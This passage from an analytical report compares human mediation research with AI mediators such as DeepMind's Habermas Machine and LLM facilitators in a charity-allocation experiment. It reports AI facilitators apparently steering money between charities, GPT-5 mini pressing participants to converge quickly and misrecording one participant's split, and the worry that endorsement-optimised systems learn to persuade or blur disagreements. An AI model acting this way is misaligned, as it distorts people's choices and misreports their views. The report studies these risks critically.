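| Reflecting | No clear link | No clear link | More joint control and understanding | Less likely |
| Offering | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
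| Directing | Not a separate group | Not a separate group | Mediator seen as less respectful and more one-sided | No clear link |
| More caucus time | More pressure and control by the mediator | No clear link | Mediator seen as more respectful and less one-sided | No clear link |

Eliciting looks best, but its link with agreement is partly a result of how eliciting was measured. The researchers counted summarising an agreement, or giving the parties a written one, as eliciting, and mediators do these things mostly when the parties have already settled. The link between eliciting and feeling less pressure is harder to dismiss, because Charkoudian controlled for whether the parties had reached agreement.

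Judging mediators by their settlement rate can undervalue reflecting. In the custody study, more reflecting was associated with fewer agreements on the day. But parents were also more likely to say that they had listened to and understood each other, and six months later they reported being better able to talk about their concerns and work as a team. When mediators combined reflecting with eliciting, the overall effect on agreement was positive. A developer who trained an AI mediator only to maximise agreement might train it not to reflect.

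The two studies had conflicting results on caucus, in which the mediator meets privately with one side. Small claims litigants who spent more of the session in caucus reported more control by the mediator, and their cases were more likely to return to court for enforcement. Parents in custody cases thought better of a mediator who used caucus more, but felt more hopeless afterward and less convinced that they could solve problems with the other parent. Perhaps a private meeting makes the mediator seem attentive but leaves the parties no better at dealing with each other. Caucus took up an average of only 8 percent of the time in small claims and 2 percent in custody, so a few sessions may account for these results. The Habermas Machine keeps its participants apart throughout, which is far outside this range.

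Parents whose mediators did more directing were also more likely to file contested motions in the year after the custody decision.

Small claims litigants reported more mutual understanding and joint control when at least one mediator shared their race. The researchers asked each person's race but didn't ask about the role it played. They think the result partly reflects the many African American litigants and white mediators in Baltimore. A party's sense of having a fair hearing can therefore depend on whether a mediator shares their race, which no rule about technique would address.

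These studies are more informative than surveys of mediators about their own work, but they have weaknesses. Techniques were not assigned at random, so mediators may have chosen them in response to something the researchers did not measure. Charkoudian tested many outcomes, so some of the significant results could be due to chance. The researchers reached fewer than half of the participants for the later interviews. Charkoudian also ran Community Mediation Maryland, and community centres supplied many of the mediators, so a replication by someone else would be valuable. Mediators may also behave better when observed. Wolters Kluwer's *More on Field-Based Mediation Research*, written by a mediator who has often had observers, argues that their presence makes it much harder to obtain repeatable data.

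Another weakness of the Maryland method is that it would probably miss what happened to Paul. The researchers counted statements by type but did not record whose plan each one helped. A mediator who asked thoughtful follow-up questions about only one party's proposal would score highly on eliciting. The low ratings for pressure don't rule this out, since a party cannot report pressure they did not notice. To detect selective facilitation in an AI tool, a researcher would need to measure how much attention it gave to each option.

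### Is the right to refuse enough?

Nancy Welsh, a law professor, argued in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (2001) that court programmes had gradually narrowed the meaning of self-determination. Early advocates of mediation expected the parties to speak for themselves, decide which considerations mattered, and invent their own solutions. As courts sent more lawsuits to mediation, lawyers did more of the talking and mediators did more evaluating. According to Welsh, the parties kept only the right to refuse a settlement. She proposed a short cooling-off period before a mediated agreement became binding, so that people could at least exercise that right without the mediator present.

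The definition in the current Model Standards is broader than this, but courts usually ask only whether somebody forced the party to sign. Paul's case shows how much the narrower test leaves out. He was free to refuse and did, but he never got a proper discussion of what he wanted.

Courts also have an incentive to play down the fact that mediation is voluntary. In a study of how litigants decide whether to try mediation or a settlement conference, Maryland Courts found that people were less likely to try either if told it was voluntary, and more likely if a judge directed them to. A programme that wanted more cases would therefore do better to say less about mediation being voluntary, which the codes require mediators to explain. Developers who measure an AI tool's success by how many people use it would face the same temptation.

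Mediation can still be better than going to trial. In *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter compared small claims litigants who used mediation or a settlement conference with those who went straight to trial. The first group reported a greater sense of empowerment and voice. This finding doesn't answer Welsh's complaint that mediation was supposed to offer more than a better experience than court.

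James Coben, also a law professor, was harsher in *Gollum, Meet Sméagol* (2004). He argued that manipulation is routine in mediation and that mediators' talk of neutrality and self-determination obscures it. On this view, the profession should admit to this influence and debate which uses of it are acceptable.

The evidence suggests that mediators routinely influence the parties, but it does not establish that they routinely manipulate them. In the British recordings, mediators regularly pushed towards particular outcomes without saying so, and the Maryland mediators promoted their own solutions even in programmes committed to letting the parties find theirs. But suggesting a solution openly is not manipulation, and no study cited here measured how often mediators deceive people.

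### Does evaluation help parties choose?

Many mediators would reply that some of this influence is useful. They defend evaluation and reality-testing, in which the mediator makes a party think through what will happen without a settlement. People cannot make an informed choice about an offer without knowing what they would probably get in court. If they have no lawyer, the mediator may be the only person who can tell them, and a mediator who keeps quiet helps whichever side knows more.

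The divorce mediator's essay *Facilitative, Evaluative, and Transformational are FUNCTIONS, not TYPES of Divorce Mediation* (2025) argues that many mediators withhold legal information because they confuse it with advice on strategy. In the essay's example, a spouse announces that he or she will not pay child support, or will keep the house and all the savings because he or she earned the money. The mediator can give the legal information that Massachusetts requires child support and treats property from the marriage as belonging to both spouses.

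This is a good argument for telling parties what the law is, but a weaker one for telling them what the mediator would do. Parties are also unlikely to discount a neutral mediator's prediction of what a judge would do, even if it is wrong.

The Maryland results give little support to either side. Mediators who offered more opinions and solutions did not get more agreements, and the parties did not report more pressure. In the custody study, offering opinions and solutions had no significant effect on any outcome measured. In small claims, however, parties who had received more of them were less satisfied with the outcome months later, less likely to recommend the process, and less likely to say that they had changed their approach to conflict. Greatbatch and Dingwall had suggested in 1989 that parties whom a mediator steers might accept token agreements to end the session and then not honour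 them. But small claims cases in which the mediator offered more opinions and solutions were not more likely to return to court for enforcement.

These results are a poor test of evaluation as commercial mediators practise it. Only 7 percent of the small claims participants had a lawyer in the session, and no lawyers attended the custody sessions. The long-term measure also combined accurate statements about the law with personal opinions and suggested terms, so it cannot show which of them people later regretted.

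Other research does not settle the question. In 2013 the American Bar Association's dispute resolution section set up a task force to review studies of mediators' techniques because, according to Wissler and Weiner's *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?* (2017), mediators' claims about the best approach often rested on assumption and anecdote. In *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force* (2018), Roselle Wissler, the review's principal author, counts 47 studies, 39 of them on mediation. The task force thought that evaluations and recommendations could increase settlement but could also harm the parties' relationship and their view of the process. Shack (2017), in *Which Mediator Techniques Are Most Effective?*, found it hard to draw broad conclusions from the review. ABI's *2017 ABA Report on Research of Mediation Techniques* calls each technique effective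 "except when it isn't". Wissler and Hinshaw's survey of mediators is newer, but it relies on what mediators say they did.

Users disagree about evaluation too. *Reports of ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Forces* (Herman, 2018) describes an earlier bar association task force that ran focus groups and surveys between 2006 and 2008 about civil cases in which the parties had lawyers. A substantial minority of users and lawyers did not want the mediator's opinion. A mediator can deal with this by asking the parties first, which also respects their choice of process.

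The Maryland studies did not compare settlements with what a court would have awarded or what a well-informed party would have accepted, so it is still unknown whether evaluation helps people choose well. Until someone tests this, the most defensible practice is for mediators to give legal information when the parties want it and to be more reluctant to promote their own solutions.

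## Does the Habermas Machine leave participants free to decide?

Unlike the observers in Maryland, Google DeepMind's researchers could control what the mediator did. They could hide people's criticism from the Habermas Machine, or replace its statements with the other participants' raw opinions, and compare the results. Participants had real influence over the text and seldom felt pushed. But a group could not reject every statement, and the experiments do not show why its members' positions moved closer together.

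### How the system writes a statement

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16, one of the questions in the experiments that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues ran in 2023. They never meet or exchange messages. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. In the experiments, opinions averaged 65 words and usually included a reason.

A language model called the generative model reads the five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly. A second and much smaller model, the reward model, then estimates how much each of the five people would agree with each candidate. It learned to do this from earlier participants' rankings, which the researchers broke down into pairs of the form "this person preferred statement A to statement B". They fitted a standard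 formula, the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the two statements have the same score, the model gives each a 50% chance of being the favourite. If one statement leads by one point, its chance is 73%.

The system uses the scores to predict how each person would rank the candidates. It treats these rankings as ballots in a simulated election, with a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. It repeats the procedure to produce several winners to show the group.

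The participants then rate and rank the statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their actual rankings. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The system drafts and selects again, using the critiques and the first winner as well as the original opinions. The participants rank the revised statements, then say whether they prefer the winning revision or the first winner. A round takes about 15 minutes, and participants know that an algorithm wrote the statements.

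People therefore choose among the shortlisted statements, but a prediction of their choices determines which statements make the shortlist. Participants cannot put their own statements on the ballot, whereas a party to a mediation can always propose terms. If the reward model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, that person has less say over the shortlist and cannot tell. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them, which would give people more control for little extra effort.

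### Participants preferred its statements

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, with 439 participants in total, and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The other members saw one statement by that person and one by the Habermas Machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. The experiment compared only first drafts, because it left out the critique phase. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. But they still received stronger endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

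The margin is modest given that the machine was compared with lay people who had only brief training, and it is not evidence that the machine's statements were more faithful. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. Someone relying on a mediator to report their position would care more about those two qualities than about clarity.

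The results on critiques matter more for self-determination. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked the revision because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but one version of the system never received them. Participants ranked the statements higher when the system received the critiques, so the preference did not come only from the work of writing them or from feeling consulted.

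An experiment with an earlier version of the system supports this. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) silently left some members' opinions out when generating a group statement, and those members were more likely to dissent from it. If the system won approval just by writing agreeable prose, leaving out their opinions would not have had this effect.

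### Could a group say no?

Individual participants had most of the freedom that Standard I of the Model Standards protects. Nobody else in the group could see what they wrote or how they voted. They could strongly disagree with a statement, rank it last, criticise it and keep their own view. After 60.3% of rounds, participants reported that their view had not changed.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that participants surveyed afterwards almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view and usually felt that they had affected the outcome. The process also stopped after one round of critiques whether or not people agreed, so the system could not wear anyone down the way an all-day mediation can. Like the low pressure ratings in Maryland, though, the survey answers would not reflect any influence that people did not notice.

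The group as a whole had less freedom. A ranked election always produces a winner, even if every voter dislikes every candidate, and the procedure that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe has no option to reject all the statements. At the end, participants choose only between a first draft and a revision. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández objects that the design prevents a deliberation from ending without an explicit agreement, or with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable.

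This is right about the procedure, though a winning statement can record that the group is divided. But the statement is still not an agreement in the mediator's sense. If the builder in the roof dispute turns down a mediator's proposal, there is no deal, whereas a group statement can win and carry the group's name even if one of five participants rejects it.

Participants' freedom to decide mattered little in the experiments, because the statements bound nobody. It would matter more if a council published one as the view of its residents. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe the system's outputs as proposals that participants can criticise, refine, and finally approve or reject. Each member can reject a proposal, but for the group to be able to reject them all, organisers would need to add "none of these" to the ballot. They should also publish how strongly people endorsed the winning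 statement.

The procedure did more to prevent coercion than to inform people. Citizens' assemblies normally include fact-finding and expert testimony, but the virtual assembly used to test the system included neither. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. Fifteen minutes per question is too little time for the information and advice that the 2025 Family Standards call for. The researchers recommend using the system only as part of a larger deliberative process, which could supply the missing information and time without any change to the software.

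### Endorsement as a training goal

Standard I.B of the Model Standards forbids a mediator to undermine a party's choice for the sake of a higher settlement rate. Two parts of the Habermas Machine serve a similar goal, winning people's approval. The generative model learned from statements people had rated highly, and the reward model picks the candidates it expects people to rank highly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that tests removing parts of the system showed that the simulated election did most to secure endorsement. The system's main advantage over an ordinary chatbot asked to find common ground is therefore its ability to predict what people will approve.

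A system can seek approval without breaking the standard, which prohibits undermining people's choices but allows a mediator to want agreement. Mediators also predict what people will accept when they make a proposal. The concern is what a system might learn to do to get approval. People may approve a statement because it reports their views accurately or offers a compromise nobody had thought of. They may also approve it because it is vague, leaves out the hardest part of the disagreement, or persuades them to agree.

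The training treats a statement that changed someone's mind the same as one that matched what they already thought, because it uses the rankings people gave after reading the statements. Suppose someone opposes votes at 16, reads a well-written paragraph in favour, and ranks it first. The reward model learns that people with that opinion like that kind of paragraph. The researchers did not train the system to change anyone's mind, but nothing in the training discouraged it.

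There is some evidence about which of these routes the system took. Its statements were not obviously vague, since the outside raters found them more informative than the human ones. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry that with much larger groups, maximising endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The experiments on critiques and omitted opinions suggest that people's approval depended at least partly on whether the text reflected what they had written. None of these experiments measured whether the statements left out points of conflict.

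*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a broader objection from a critic named Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy to reason together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply to this line of criticism that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse a statement because it describes a fair process or a disagreement they accept. That is possible, but a statement that the group is split reaches the participants only if the reward model predicts they will prefer it to the alternatives.

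The Habermas Machine is thus trained for a goal close to that of a mediator who wants a high settlement rate, but it can influence participants only through how it words a few paragraphs and which ones it shows. It cannot threaten anyone, invent a deadline or keep talking to the one person who is holding out. A conversational system trained for the same goal would have many more ways to influence participants and would need closer scrutiny.

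### Why did people's positions converge?

Before and after the session, participants rated how much they agreed with a fixed proposition on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". Tessler, Bakker and colleagues defined group agreement as the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. If four people agree and one disagrees, the gap is 80% minus 20%, or 60 percentage points. In a three-to-two split, it is 20 points.

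Across three sets of groups with 1,692 participants in total, group agreement rose modestly, by about eight points on average. The measure rises by 40 points when one person changes sides and turns a three-to-two split into four-to-one, so the average rise would be eight points if this happened in one discussion out of five and nothing changed in the rest. In one of the three sets, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

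As a control, 372 other people in 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement did not change. The researchers conclude that mediation, rather than mere exposure to other views, reduced division. But the people in the control group could not reply to one another, so their results are weak evidence of what an ordinary conversation would have done. They also wrote no critiques, so they put less thought into each question than the people who used the system.

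Critics suspect that the system only finds wording everyone can accept. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, asks in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* whether it produces a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions unresolved. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the result "underdetermined", because people's rankings of statements don't show whether a group reasoned its way to common ground or accepted convenient wording.

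This is a good reason not to treat endorsement as agreement, but it is less persuasive against the finding on convergence. Participants rated the same proposition before and after, and a vague group statement does not change what "Taxes are too high" means, so their stated positions did move.

Positions drifted toward the side that had started with more support, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. This may have been conformity, since people who learn what their group thinks sometimes move toward it without finding its reasons any better. But two results count against the idea that people simply followed the majority. People in the control group could also see which way the others leaned, and they did not converge. And Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no relationship between how many of the statements leaned toward the majority and how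 far people moved that way.

Participants could still feel more social pressure from a single text labelled as the group's view than from a handful of separate opinions. Researchers could test this by showing some participants the same text and telling them one stranger wrote it.

People may also have trusted the text because software produced it. Sætra warns that they might engage less critically with a statement they regard as neutral. In a letter to *Science*, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants' trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method, according to a summary in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They call for research on how such perceptions affect outcomes. If they are right, people's consent to the result is less informed than it looks, even if the statement itself is accurate.

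The explanation most favourable to the system is that it made other people's reasons easier to absorb. Its users read one organised paragraph, while the control group read several uneven ones. The more strongly someone endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the rest of their group's starting positions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. The result fits that account, but people who were open to persuasion from the beginning might both endorse the statement more strongly and shift more.

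The participants' own reports are hard to interpret. They said they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed their view in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of rounds, participants must have said their view was unchanged and still preferred the group's text to their own. The system may have put their view better than they could, or they may have adopted part of someone else's without noticing, which should worry anyone concerned about undue influence.

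### A way to separate reasoning from conformity

Flechtner proposes a measure that could help, the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements of relevant values and arguments, and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates one correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the policies. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations.

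Suppose two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.1. The gap is 0.5 and the index is 0. If they talk and discover that they want similar policies, and the policy correlation rises to 0.6 as well, the index rises to 1. Two people who disagree about policy as much as they disagree about the considerations also score 1, so agreement alone does not raise the index.

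The index could fall if a group using the Habermas Machine converged on a policy while its members weighed the considerations as differently as before. A fall would suggest conformity or clever wording, while a rise would strengthen the case that reasoning produced the convergence. In twelve human citizens' assemblies that Flechtner uses for comparison, the index rose by about 0.1 on average. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues did not collect ratings of considerations, so nobody can calculate the index from their results.

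Flechtner's own experiments are less relevant here because they tested groups of five AI agents in discussion with each other, not a model drafting text from people's opinions. The agents talked as respectfully as people but started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human groups, which is a reason not to let AI agents stand in for citizens. Flechtner also doubts that the system can predict rankings, arguing that language models struggle to produce coherent rankings themselves. But the evidence for this comes from off-the-shelf models, whereas DeepMind trained its reward model on human rankings for this one task.

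### Human mediators had a similar effect

The AI may not have had any special power to persuade. In an exploratory analysis of the contest with human mediators, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that this convergence may come from the caucus process, in which people deal only with a go-between, rather than from anything distinctive about the AI.

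This evidence is weak. Participants in those rounds had read both the machine's statement and the person's, so either could have influenced them. The researchers also selected rounds in which a lay mediator had done unusually well. But the result does make one alternative explanation less likely. The contest had no critique phase, so people's positions can apparently converge without their writing critiques.

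If the finding holds, anyone who writes the only text a group sees can bring its members closer together. That influence could still be harmful, because human mediators can also favour an outcome without anyone noticing.

### Which way did people move?

Convergence need not favour either side of an issue. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues could examine its direction in the virtual citizens' assembly because all the groups discussed the same nine questions. The Sortition Foundation, a specialist in random selection, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Group agreement rose as it had in the earlier experiments, and on several questions groups that had no contact with each other moved in the same direction.

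| Position | Before | After | Evidence for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |
| Oppose universal free childcare from birth | 33% | 41% | Not statistically significant |

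Views on Brexit did not change. The shift on asylum was the most striking because it turned a minority position into a narrow majority. A government that had commissioned this assembly would have received a different majority answer on asylum at the end than at the beginning. Most of the clearer shifts were toward positions usually associated with the left, but the one on national pride was not.

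The researchers describe these results as exploratory, and the assembly had no control group, so the shift on asylum could have been caused by the Habermas Machine or simply by spending 15 minutes thinking about the subject. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared people who used an AI reflection tool with people who did not. Participants moved by about a third of a point against facial recognition technology, and by about as much against work requirements for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Both groups moved in the same direction. This supports the paper's claim that the tool did not systematically steer people, although equal averages could conceal individuals whom it pushed in opposite directions.

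### The test for bias

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether bias in the language model could explain the shifts. They used software to convert each opinion and group statement into numbers representing its meaning, then placed it on a line from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree". For each discussion, they calculated the share of statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If slanted statements were moving people, groups that saw a larger share on the "agree" side should have moved further toward agreement. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship and concluded that the shifts were not due to bias in the AI.

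That conclusion is too strong. The estimated effect was positive, at 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07. As a share of the group, that is about 11 percentage points more people moving toward "agree" when every statement leaned that way than when every statement leaned against. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 25 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one larger than the shift on asylum.

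The measurement was also rough. When the researchers placed participants' own written opinions on the same line, the positions accounted for only 41% of the variation in their ratings of the propositions. Such noise tends to hide real relationships. The test also compares discussions with each other, so it would have trouble detecting a slant that was similar in all of them.

Even a precise version would miss some kinds of influence. A statement can match the group's median view exactly and still give one side's best argument and the other side's worst, and a single score for agreement or disagreement would not detect this. Similarly, Paul's mediator never openly supported letting Hazel keep the house, but asked follow-up questions only about that plan.

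A better test would be to slant the system deliberately. Researchers could build versions that lean by known amounts, in position or in the quality of the arguments. They could then show each version's statements to groups that start with similar opinions and compare where the groups end up. This would show how much slant it takes to move people, and so how small a bias developers need to be able to detect.

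Small biases could matter if the system grows. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a mathematical model and simulations with real data to show how a bias that AI introduces into people's messages can grow as it spreads through a social network. The paper also reports an audit of a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. The audit found that explanations of posts about abortion slanted toward the pro-life side, and traced the slant to one part of the instructions that X gave the model.

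Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose a way to scale up the Habermas Machine that carries a similar risk, even though its participants do not form a network. A thousand residents would split into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, merge those statements in clusters of ten, and then merge the results. A slant too slight to detect at one table could enter at all three stages. But people could inspect the statements at every level and see where their table's view had disappeared.

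### Newer models

The tested system used versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also tried Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model, with instructions but no special training. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the small Chinchilla reward model outperformed Gemini, mainly because the researchers had trained the Chinchilla model on people's preferences for this task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the comparison is a poor guide to how a current model would do.

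Later work has reused this kind of data without repeating the experiment. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies the vulnerability and robustness of AI-written collective statements, using opinions from a 2023 British experiment with the same stages and 1,034 participants. The dataset presents each group's opinions in about 20 different orders, because a model's output can depend on which opinion comes first. This is a useful fairness check, since nobody's influence should depend on their place in a list. But the analysis uses only the opinions participants wrote at the start, so it cannot establish whether they would have endorsed a newer model's statements or changed their minds after reading them.

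A more capable model would probably write statements that people like better. It might also change their views more, for good reasons or bad ones. Anyone building such a tool on a current model would therefore need to repeat the control group and the bias test rather than rely on DeepMind's results from 2023.

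## Do AI facilitators steer what groups decide?

A live facilitator has more ways to influence a group than the Habermas Machine. It can ask questions, call on people who have said little, repeat one person's suggestion, and announce that the group agrees. Any of these could steer the group's decision, intentionally or not.

The most direct test so far is the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues. They conclude that AI facilitators moved money between charities without bringing groups closer to agreement. The evidence that money moved is suggestive but weaker than their summary implies.

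### The charity experiment

Parisi and colleagues ran two studies in November 2025. Groups of three went through three rounds, each covering three of nine charities, whose causes ranged from relief in Sudan to animal welfare. In each round, participants privately divided a budget among the three charities, discussed the split in a five-minute text chat, then privately divided the budget again. The more closely a group agreed, the more say it had in how $7,200 of real money was divided, which gave participants a reason to seek agreement.

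Study 1, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. Each group worked with all three in random order. The models received only a short instruction to help the group explore its options and move towards an exact split. Every round had a facilitator.

Study 2, with 675 people, used Gemini throughout. Each group had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two AI facilitators. The summarising facilitator had instructions to recap people's views without suggesting figures or adding ideas. The "principles" facilitator watched for six problems, such as a silent member or an agreement that nobody had justified, and responded with a brief question or prompt. Both sets of instructions described the facilitator as neutral. The researchers chose fast models that could keep up with a live chat, and newer models may behave differently.

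### Groups agreed no more than before

The researchers scored agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how far apart the three members are on each charity with how far apart their figures would be if someone shuffled all nine at random:

alpha = 1 − (average squared gap on the same charity / average squared gap between any two figures)

They then rescaled it, so that 100 means identical splits and 25 means no more agreement than chance.

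Suppose two members want to split money among three charities 60/20/20 and the third wants 20/60/20. The average squared gap is 711 between two members' allocations to the same charity and 800 between any two allocations, so alpha is 0.11 and the score is 33. If the third member moves halfway, to 40/40/20, the score rises to 78. If all three settle on 60/20/20, it reaches 100.

In Study 2, the average score before discussion was about 51 in every condition. It rose by 28.9 points with no facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles facilitator. These differences were not statistically significant. On this measure, groups with the principles facilitator improved slightly less than groups with no facilitator, although Parisi and colleagues call the effects of facilitation "consistently positive". Facilitators had little room to raise scores further, because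 at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with a perfect score.

### Which charities gained or lost

The Global Fund for Women's average final allocation was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising facilitator, than in unfacilitated rounds. In Study 1, Gemini with its short instruction was associated with higher allocations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare.

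A charity in a three-way split gets 33.3% on average, so gaining or losing 5.5 points changes its money by about a sixth. On a $900 budget, a loss of that size means $250 instead of $300. The sums in the experiment were small. If both shifts are real, they cost the Global Fund for Women very roughly $65 of the $6,281 that Study 2 gave away. The researchers cite the final payouts as evidence that steering had financial consequences, but those totals combine rounds with and without a facilitator, so they cannot show what the facilitators changed.

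The steering analysis was exploratory. The researchers designed the studies to measure consensus, found the shifts while looking at individual charities, and report no correction for multiple comparisons. Nine charities and two strategies allow 18 comparisons, so at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce about one false positive. The Global Fund for Women result would probably remain significant after a correction, since its reported p-value is below 0.001 and a strict correction for 18 tests would require a p-value below 0.0028.

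Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. People who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same figures, so a test that counted a group's three members separately would overstate the evidence. The comparison also used final allocations without subtracting what people wanted before they talked. Both facilitators were compared with the same set of groups that had no facilitator, and only about 75 of those groups would have discussed the Global Fund for Women. If those groups happened to favor it more than usual, both facilitators would seem to have lowered its share.

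The evidence for the animal welfare result is weaker still. Study 1 had no unfacilitated rounds, so its baseline had to come from different people in Study 2. Steering is plausible here but not established. Repeating the study with the charity and the direction of the expected shift specified in advance could settle the question.

### What the facilitators wrote

Parisi and colleagues suggest that a neutral facilitator might shift how a group divides money among charities by repeating proposals. When the facilitator restates a proposed split, an unusual suggestion can become the figure from which everyone else adjusts, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people disagreed more, which fits this account.

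But the account comes from reading transcripts, and it does not explain the main result. Repeating an outlier could raise a charity's share as easily as lower it, so it is unclear why the Global Fund for Women lost under both strategies. The researchers also say that the summarising facilitator was especially likely to restate splits, yet the principles facilitator had the larger effect.

The facilitators had plenty of opportunity to influence people. In Study 1, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote more than four-fifths of the words in their discussions. In five minutes, a typical group with GPT-5 mini wrote about 100 words in total, while the facilitator wrote nearly 580. Even the principles facilitator in Study 2, the briefest of the five, wrote almost half of the words in its discussions.

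In one published transcript, a group was dividing money between two animal charities and housing for orphans. One member had proposed 40/40/20, and another had chosen 50/50/0 but was happy to change. Gemini restated both splits, pointed out that the second left the orphans with nothing, and asked whether the group was set on funding only animals. The first member offered to move to 50/50. Gemini then put 50/50/0 to the group, and everyone accepted within three minutes of the start. Gemini also invited someone to argue for the orphans, and the members seemed pleased with the result, so they may have chosen the same split without it.

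GPT-5 mini's conduct in another transcript would worry a mediator more. It opened by proposing three splits, and one participant picked one of them. It then kept averaging people's figures and asked for changes of about five points "so we can converge quickly". One participant wanted to give the rainforest charity nothing, while the average gave it 13%, so a five-point change would not have closed that gap. Under the 2025 Family Standards, a mediator must never pressure parties into settlement, and GPT-5 mini came close to doing so.

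The same facilitator also misreported someone's position. A participant had asked for 40% for children, 40% for Sudan and 20% for the rainforest, and repeated near the end that the 20% was for the rainforest. GPT-5 mini recorded 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan. That raised the rainforest's share of the proposed average from 14% to 21% and cut Sudan's from 52% to 45%. The chat closed four seconds later, so the error may have changed nothing, but these changes were larger than the 5.5-point shift in the headline result.

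### Feeling included and being included

Participants in Study 2 preferred facilitated discussions to unfacilitated ones. In nearly 200 comments explaining why, they mentioned inclusion, for example that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard.

The chats show no such improvement, a gap that Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion". They measured inequality as the variance in how many messages each member sent. It was 2.22 with no facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles one, and these differences are well within the margin of error. The principles facilitator selected "invite quiet voices" as its strategy 252 times in 225 discussions, though it did not post a message every time. Participants also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present.

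The illusion may be smaller than the phrase suggests. After each round, participants rated whether they had felt heard and understood, and the average was 4.5 out of five without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. People credited the facilitator with including everyone, but did not report feeling more included themselves. Counting messages is also a narrow measure of inclusion, because a facilitator who accurately repeats a quiet member's only remark has arguably included that person, even if they write nothing more.

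The paper has less support for its claim that participants reported greater trust in the process under the conditions where facilitators steered most. The survey contained no question about trust, and satisfaction averaged 4.5 in all three conditions of Study 2. Participants did report that they preferred having a facilitator, but this might be because it was novel or because it kept the discussion organised.

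User preference is a poor guide to a facilitator's performance. In Study 1, participants rated Claude 4.5 Haiku lowest for making the discussion productive, at 3.1 out of 5, while the other two facilitators scored above 4. Haiku also wrote the least. A developer choosing a facilitator by user ratings would have dropped it, even though its groups had the largest average rise in agreement.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found nearly the reverse pattern. They gave 281 groups of five a "hidden profile" task, in which each member holds different facts and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. The groups had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Some had no facilitator, some saw one message urging them to share information, and others had either a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator knew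 any facts about the cities.

Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 47% of the human-facilitated groups and 39% of those with no facilitator. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25%. Although participation was more equal, members of AI-facilitated groups did not feel they had contributed more or had more influence.

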